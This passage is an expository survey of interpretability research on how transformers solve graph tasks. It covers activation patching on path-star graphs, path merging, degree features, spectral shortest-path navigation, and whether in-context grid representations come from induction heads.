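In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from one run of the model, inserts it into a run on a different input and checks whether the output changes. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues did this in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) with pairs of prompts that described different graphs but ended at the same node. Prompts for two graphs that differ by one edge swap allow a closer comparison because all but two tokens match. The test proposed below adapts their method to the swap used in the output tests, which exchanges the 9 in 4 9 with the 8 in 1 8.

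With target 5, the correct leading node is 1 before the swap and 4 after it. Let Δ be the model's score for 4 minus its score for 1, taken before the softmax. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the model on both lists and save the activations from the second.
2. Run it on the first list again, but replace the activation at one position and layer with the saved one.
3. Repeat this for every position and layer, and calculate

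E = (Δ_patched − Δ_before) / (Δ_after − Δ_before)

E is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the model all the way to its preference on the swapped graph. If the model is guessing, Δ hardly differs between the two lists, so the denominator is close to zero and E is meaningless. In that case, the raw values of Δ are the result to report.

If the model traces the arm, the patch's effect should begin at the two changed tokens and move to later positions in higher layers, ending at the 7, after which the model makes its choice. A patch at the input has to cover both changed tokens, because replacing only the 9 in 4 9 would give a graph in which 4 and 1 both lead to 5.

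Two patching results follow from the architecture, so they aren't evidence of tracing. Patching activations before the first changed token has no effect, because the causal mask makes them identical in both runs. Patching the final position after the last layer always gives E = 1, because the model computes its next token from that activation alone. Only the positions and layers in between are informative.

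The other targets provide controls. With target 10, the patches should leave the answer at 6. With target 2, they should move the answer the opposite way, from 4 to 1. A patch that just makes the model more likely to write 4 would fail the target 2 control. A patch that carries only degrees should have no effect in any of these comparisons, because the swap leaves every degree the same.

### Reachable sets that grow layer by layer

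Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the steps trained models used to find a path. Their models received a shuffled list of directed edges, a start node and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The graphs had no cycles. A problem's lookahead is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. The example graph has a lookahead of three.

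They trained six-layer models with one attention head per layer and no causal mask. Each model saw 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes, from one of three distributions:

- **Naive:** Random edges join nodes in a fixed order and always point the same way. The lookahead is usually one or two.
- **Star:** These are path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
- **Balanced:** Every lookahead up to 20 is equally common, and the construction keeps simple heuristics from being useful.

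The model trained on naive graphs got 99% of new naive graphs right, but on balanced graphs its accuracy fell from 93% at a lookahead of four to 26% at five. The model trained on balanced graphs scored at least 96% on all three kinds of graph.

The star model scored 100% on new star graphs and at least 92% at every lookahead on balanced graphs, but only 65% on naive graphs. Earlier models trained by Bachmann and Nagarajan and by Frydenlund to output only the leading node had performed at chance. The star model had no causal mask and was trained on far more examples, with varied arm lengths. Any of these differences could explain its success.

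To find out what the models had learned, Saparov and colleagues extracted a computation graph for one input at a time:

1. They ran the model and recorded its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, they set each of the final position's attention weights to zero, and then to a large value. They marked a weight as important if either change lowered the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold.
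3. They changed the weights in earlier layers in the same way, and marked those that affected either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they tested which parts of the input it depended on by replacing node numbers with unused ones and removing position information.
5. Working up from the first layer, they kept a weight only if earlier steps could have supplied the information it depended on and a path of such steps led to the output.

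They then searched these computation graphs for an algorithm they call path merging, in which the activation for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In the example, the activation for 1 would first store {1, 8} and the activation for 8 would store {8, 5}. Since both sets contain 8, the next layer can merge them into {1, 8, 5}, which shows that 1 leads to 5. The model does this for all nodes at once, and the sets can double in size with every layer. It can also store the set of nodes that lead to each node.

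Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges carried that node's information to the final position. They analysed 100 inputs for each cell of their results. In a network with random weights, they found path merging in at most 5% of inputs, so the method doesn't find it everywhere.

| Training graphs | Lookahead in the test | Correct answers | Path merging found |
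|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Balanced | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Naive | 4 | 93% | 97% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 17 | 53% | 87% |

The model trained on the full balanced distribution scores high in both columns, which is good evidence that it searches the graph. But at a lookahead of five, the extraction finds path merging in most inputs to the naive model, even though most of that model's answers are wrong. A chain of merges shows that information about the path could reach the final position, but not that the model used it to choose the right answer.

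The method also discards attention that is neither a path merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. A heuristic could therefore operate alongside path merging without appearing in the computation graph. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

The computation graphs help explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was 96% accurate at 14 but close to 50% at 17 and above. Even in the model trained on all lookaheads, only 69% to 86% of the merges combined the largest sets available. The models had six layers, more than these graphs required, so training did not favor extending the sets as far as possible in each layer.

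Extraction takes a lot of compute because the researchers have to perturb every attention weight separately. The six-layer model has about 98,000 of these weights for a 128-token input, and the number grows with the square of the input length.

### Larger graphs and written search

Models may learn path merging on small graphs but not on larger ones. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with 14 random seeds for each of several maximum graph sizes, up to about 50 nodes. As the maximum size increased, the share of runs that learned the training data fell almost to zero.

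Saparov and colleagues also varied model size from 0.9 million to 60 million weights, using graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but the training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to size. They take this as a sign that scale alone won't produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. All the models in the extraction experiments had learned their training distributions, so the computation graphs can't show what goes wrong when a model fails to learn its distribution.

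A depth-first-search scratchpad made the task easier, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then returns to the last node with an unexplored branch. The model received the edges and the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node to visit. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so they did not reduce the total computation.

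A second written format split each step in two. The model first chose a visited node that still had an unexplored branch, then named the next node on that branch. It had the same difficulty with this format. When writing out a search trace, the model still has to find the right edge among many and, when a branch ends, work out where to return.

### When degree is part of the solution

A model can use a node's degree instead of finding paths, as in the degree-based part of the connectivity models' weights, but a correct algorithm may also need degree. In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) looked for local features like this in a transformer trained on three tasks: counting a node's edges, deciding whether a node lies on a ring and predicting the length of a shortest path.

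The model receives a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens, as in *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (2022). In that design, each node has an identifier vector orthogonal to all the others, and each edge token contains the identifiers of its two nodes. An attention head can therefore find a node's edges by comparing vectors, which makes the node's degree easy to compute in an early layer.

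Using patching and probes, Shin and colleagues found degree-like features in the early layers. The later layers used these features differently in each task. When counting edges, the model used them directly. On the ring task, it gathered evidence that nodes were not on a ring, rather than detecting cycles. For shortest paths, the early features fed into a single attention head, and later layers refined an estimate of the distance.

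In their conference abstract, Shin and colleagues say that this attention head copies adjacency information. On their institute's page, they compare what it does to selecting a breadth-first search tree, which is built by visiting all nodes one edge from the start before those two edges away. Patching can show that a head matters, but determining what it computes is a further step.

In the ring task, finding a degree feature isn't enough to identify a shortcut, because a useful algorithm can also rely on degree. A node of degree one can't be on a ring. A model could ignore all such nodes, recount the remaining edges and repeat this until nothing changes, which would remove every dead-end branch. If it counts only once, it can make only a rough guess from the same feature. Even the repeated version fails on a chain that joins two rings, because the nodes in the chain keep two edges without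 being on a ring. Graphs with such chains would be a good test of how the model uses degree.

The same distinction applies to the path-star task. One correct method is to find all the target nodes and trace each one back to its leading node. It can begin with degree, like the failed scratchpad models that found the path ends without pairing them. To tell the two apart, a researcher can make two changes separately:

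- An edge swap should change the answer of a model that uses degree as a component, but not of one that relies on degree alone.
- A patch can change the degree information and leave the rest of the activation alone. This should disturb both models.

### A shortest-path algorithm based on distances between edges

A model can also solve a task by a method that its designers never considered. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs with three to ten nodes. Two-layer models reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, but one-layer models failed. The researchers found no evidence that the two-layer models used a conventional step-by-step search.

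The first layer gave each edge a vector, and edges close together in the graph had similar vectors. In the second layer, some attention heads attended to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. In the model with four heads per layer, the normalised attention to the target's edges averaged 0.87, compared with 0.04 for other edges.

Cohen and colleagues compared these vectors with coordinates from spectral graph theory. To calculate the coordinates, they first turned each edge of the original graph into a node of a new one, the line graph, and joined two of these nodes if the original edges shared an end. They then used the matrix

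L = I − K^(−1/2) A K^(−1/2)

where A is the line graph's adjacency matrix and K has the degrees of its nodes on the diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually between neighbouring edges, so their entries can serve as coordinates. The distances between the model's edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between these coordinates.

From this, they derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation:

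1. Compare the coordinates of every edge at the current node with those of every edge at the target.
2. Find the closest pair, and move along the edge that belongs to the current node.
3. Repeat until the path reaches the target.

On the example graph, the two eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue are enough. With distances scaled so that edge 8–5 is 1 from the origin, edge 7–1 is about 0.6 from 8–5, while 7–4 and 7–6 are both about 1.25 from it. The algorithm therefore chooses 1, then 8, then 5. Calculating the coordinates requires combining information from the whole graph, so the algorithm reconstructs the connection between 1 and 5 without tracing the arm backward.

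Cohen and colleagues also used the spectral account to predict when a model would fail. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges, so they expected failure if the model's internal vectors had fewer than 45 dimensions. A model with 32 dimensions failed, while one with 64 succeeded. With 32 dimensions, a model could still learn graphs with at most 25 edges, but not 35. These results support the spectral account, although a smaller model could also fail for other reasons.

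The model's progress during training also fits the account. It first learned single-edge paths, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. If it had learned to chain lookups one by one, two-edge paths should have improved before three-edge paths.

The evidence that the model uses this exact algorithm is weaker. When the researchers programmed the algorithm themselves, it found 99.32% of the shortest paths, nearly the same share as the model. But one eigenvector was enough for only about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers report how many the others needed. The 99.32% figure therefore seems to depend on choosing the number of eigenvectors separately for each graph, which a single fixed rule would not allow. The match between the edge vectors and the coordinates is also only a correlation. A more direct test would be to alter the vectors and check whether the path changes.

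### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such a representation inert. They had open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters read long random walks through a grid of unrelated words, until the activations reflected each word's position in the grid. The models then received examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word.

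On the four-by-four grid, the models got at most about 40% right. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations contained a map of the grid, but the models couldn't reliably use it for the new task. *When Graph Tokens Sink* finds a similar gap in language models that receive graphs as special tokens. These tokens can stand out in the activations even when the model doesn't use the graph information in them.

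Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to measure internal information without a probe. They compressed groups of activations into a small number of codes and calculated how much one group's code revealed about another's. In their path-finding task with decoys, the models kept information about a correct path that they didn't write out. This method avoids the risk that the probe, rather than the model, solves the problem, but like probing, it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

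To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model. An early example is *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which studied two six-layer models trained on small mazes. The prompt listed the connections between squares, separated by semicolons, and attention heads in the first layer gathered the information about each connection at the semicolon after it. The researchers isolated the features for individual connections with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features.

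The researchers then switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have and checked whether the model wrote a path as if the connection existed. This worked more reliably than switching off the feature for an existing connection. When the path changes in this way, the model must be using the stored connections, though the test doesn't show how it searches them.

Earlier researchers used linear probes to find maze connections inside models but struggled to change the models' behaviour by altering those representations. Spies and colleagues suggest that the probes may have mixed two features. One of their own models represented each connection with a feature specific to it and another shared by all connections, which a probe that finds a single direction would combine. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the researcher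 may have changed it in the wrong way.

### Graph-like geometry from local averaging

The grid experiments of Lepori and colleagues build on Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sequences of neighbouring words from a grid or ring. The model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. After enough context, the average activations of the words, drawn in two dimensions, formed the shape of the graph. Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy

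E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose sharply, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learned the structure first and then used it to predict. They also considered whether the model simply copied neighbours it had already seen, but the baseline they tried didn't reproduce the accuracy curve.

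In a published reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argued that copying by induction heads is enough, because any word that followed the current one earlier in the walk is a valid neighbour. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each position.

Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid fell from about 90% to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads left it near 85%. Spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would give about 20%, so the induction and previous-token heads account for most of the performance but perhaps not all of it.

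The grid shape survived without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour, since consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours. Starting from random vectors e_i, one round of

new vector for i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours of i

was enough to recreate the grid. Arditi notes that real attention heads transform what they copy, and that this simple model doesn't explain why the shape appears only after a long context.

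The same averaging would affect a probe on the path-star task. In the example graph, nodes 1 and 5 would both receive part of the vector for 8. If the original vectors are at right angles, the new ones for 1 and 5 have a cosine similarity of about 0.29, while those for 1 and 2 have a similarity of zero. After a single round of local averaging, a probe could then match each leading node to its target node, whether or not the model used that information to answer. With five-node arms, the two ends share no neighbour, so one round would not link them. A probe is more informative when it tests nodes that are too far apart for such averaging to link.

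Kowalyshyn and colleagues responded to Arditi with their patching experiment on the same language model. They took an activation from the final position of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended at the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's predictions almost completely to the word's neighbours in the grid, including neighbours that had never followed it in the ring prompt. Adding a single "grid minus ring" direction to the activations produced about 45% of the full change, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

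Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the whole graph. Their intervention shows that the activations carry information that affects the prediction, but that information could have come from copying in the grid prompt. A walk of 1,400 words through a 16-word grid almost certainly crosses every edge many times, so the saved activation could already contain copied neighbours. Their measure of geometry, where lower values mean a closer match to the graph, also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828. A better test of whether the model infers the graph's structure would score only edges that neither prompt contains.
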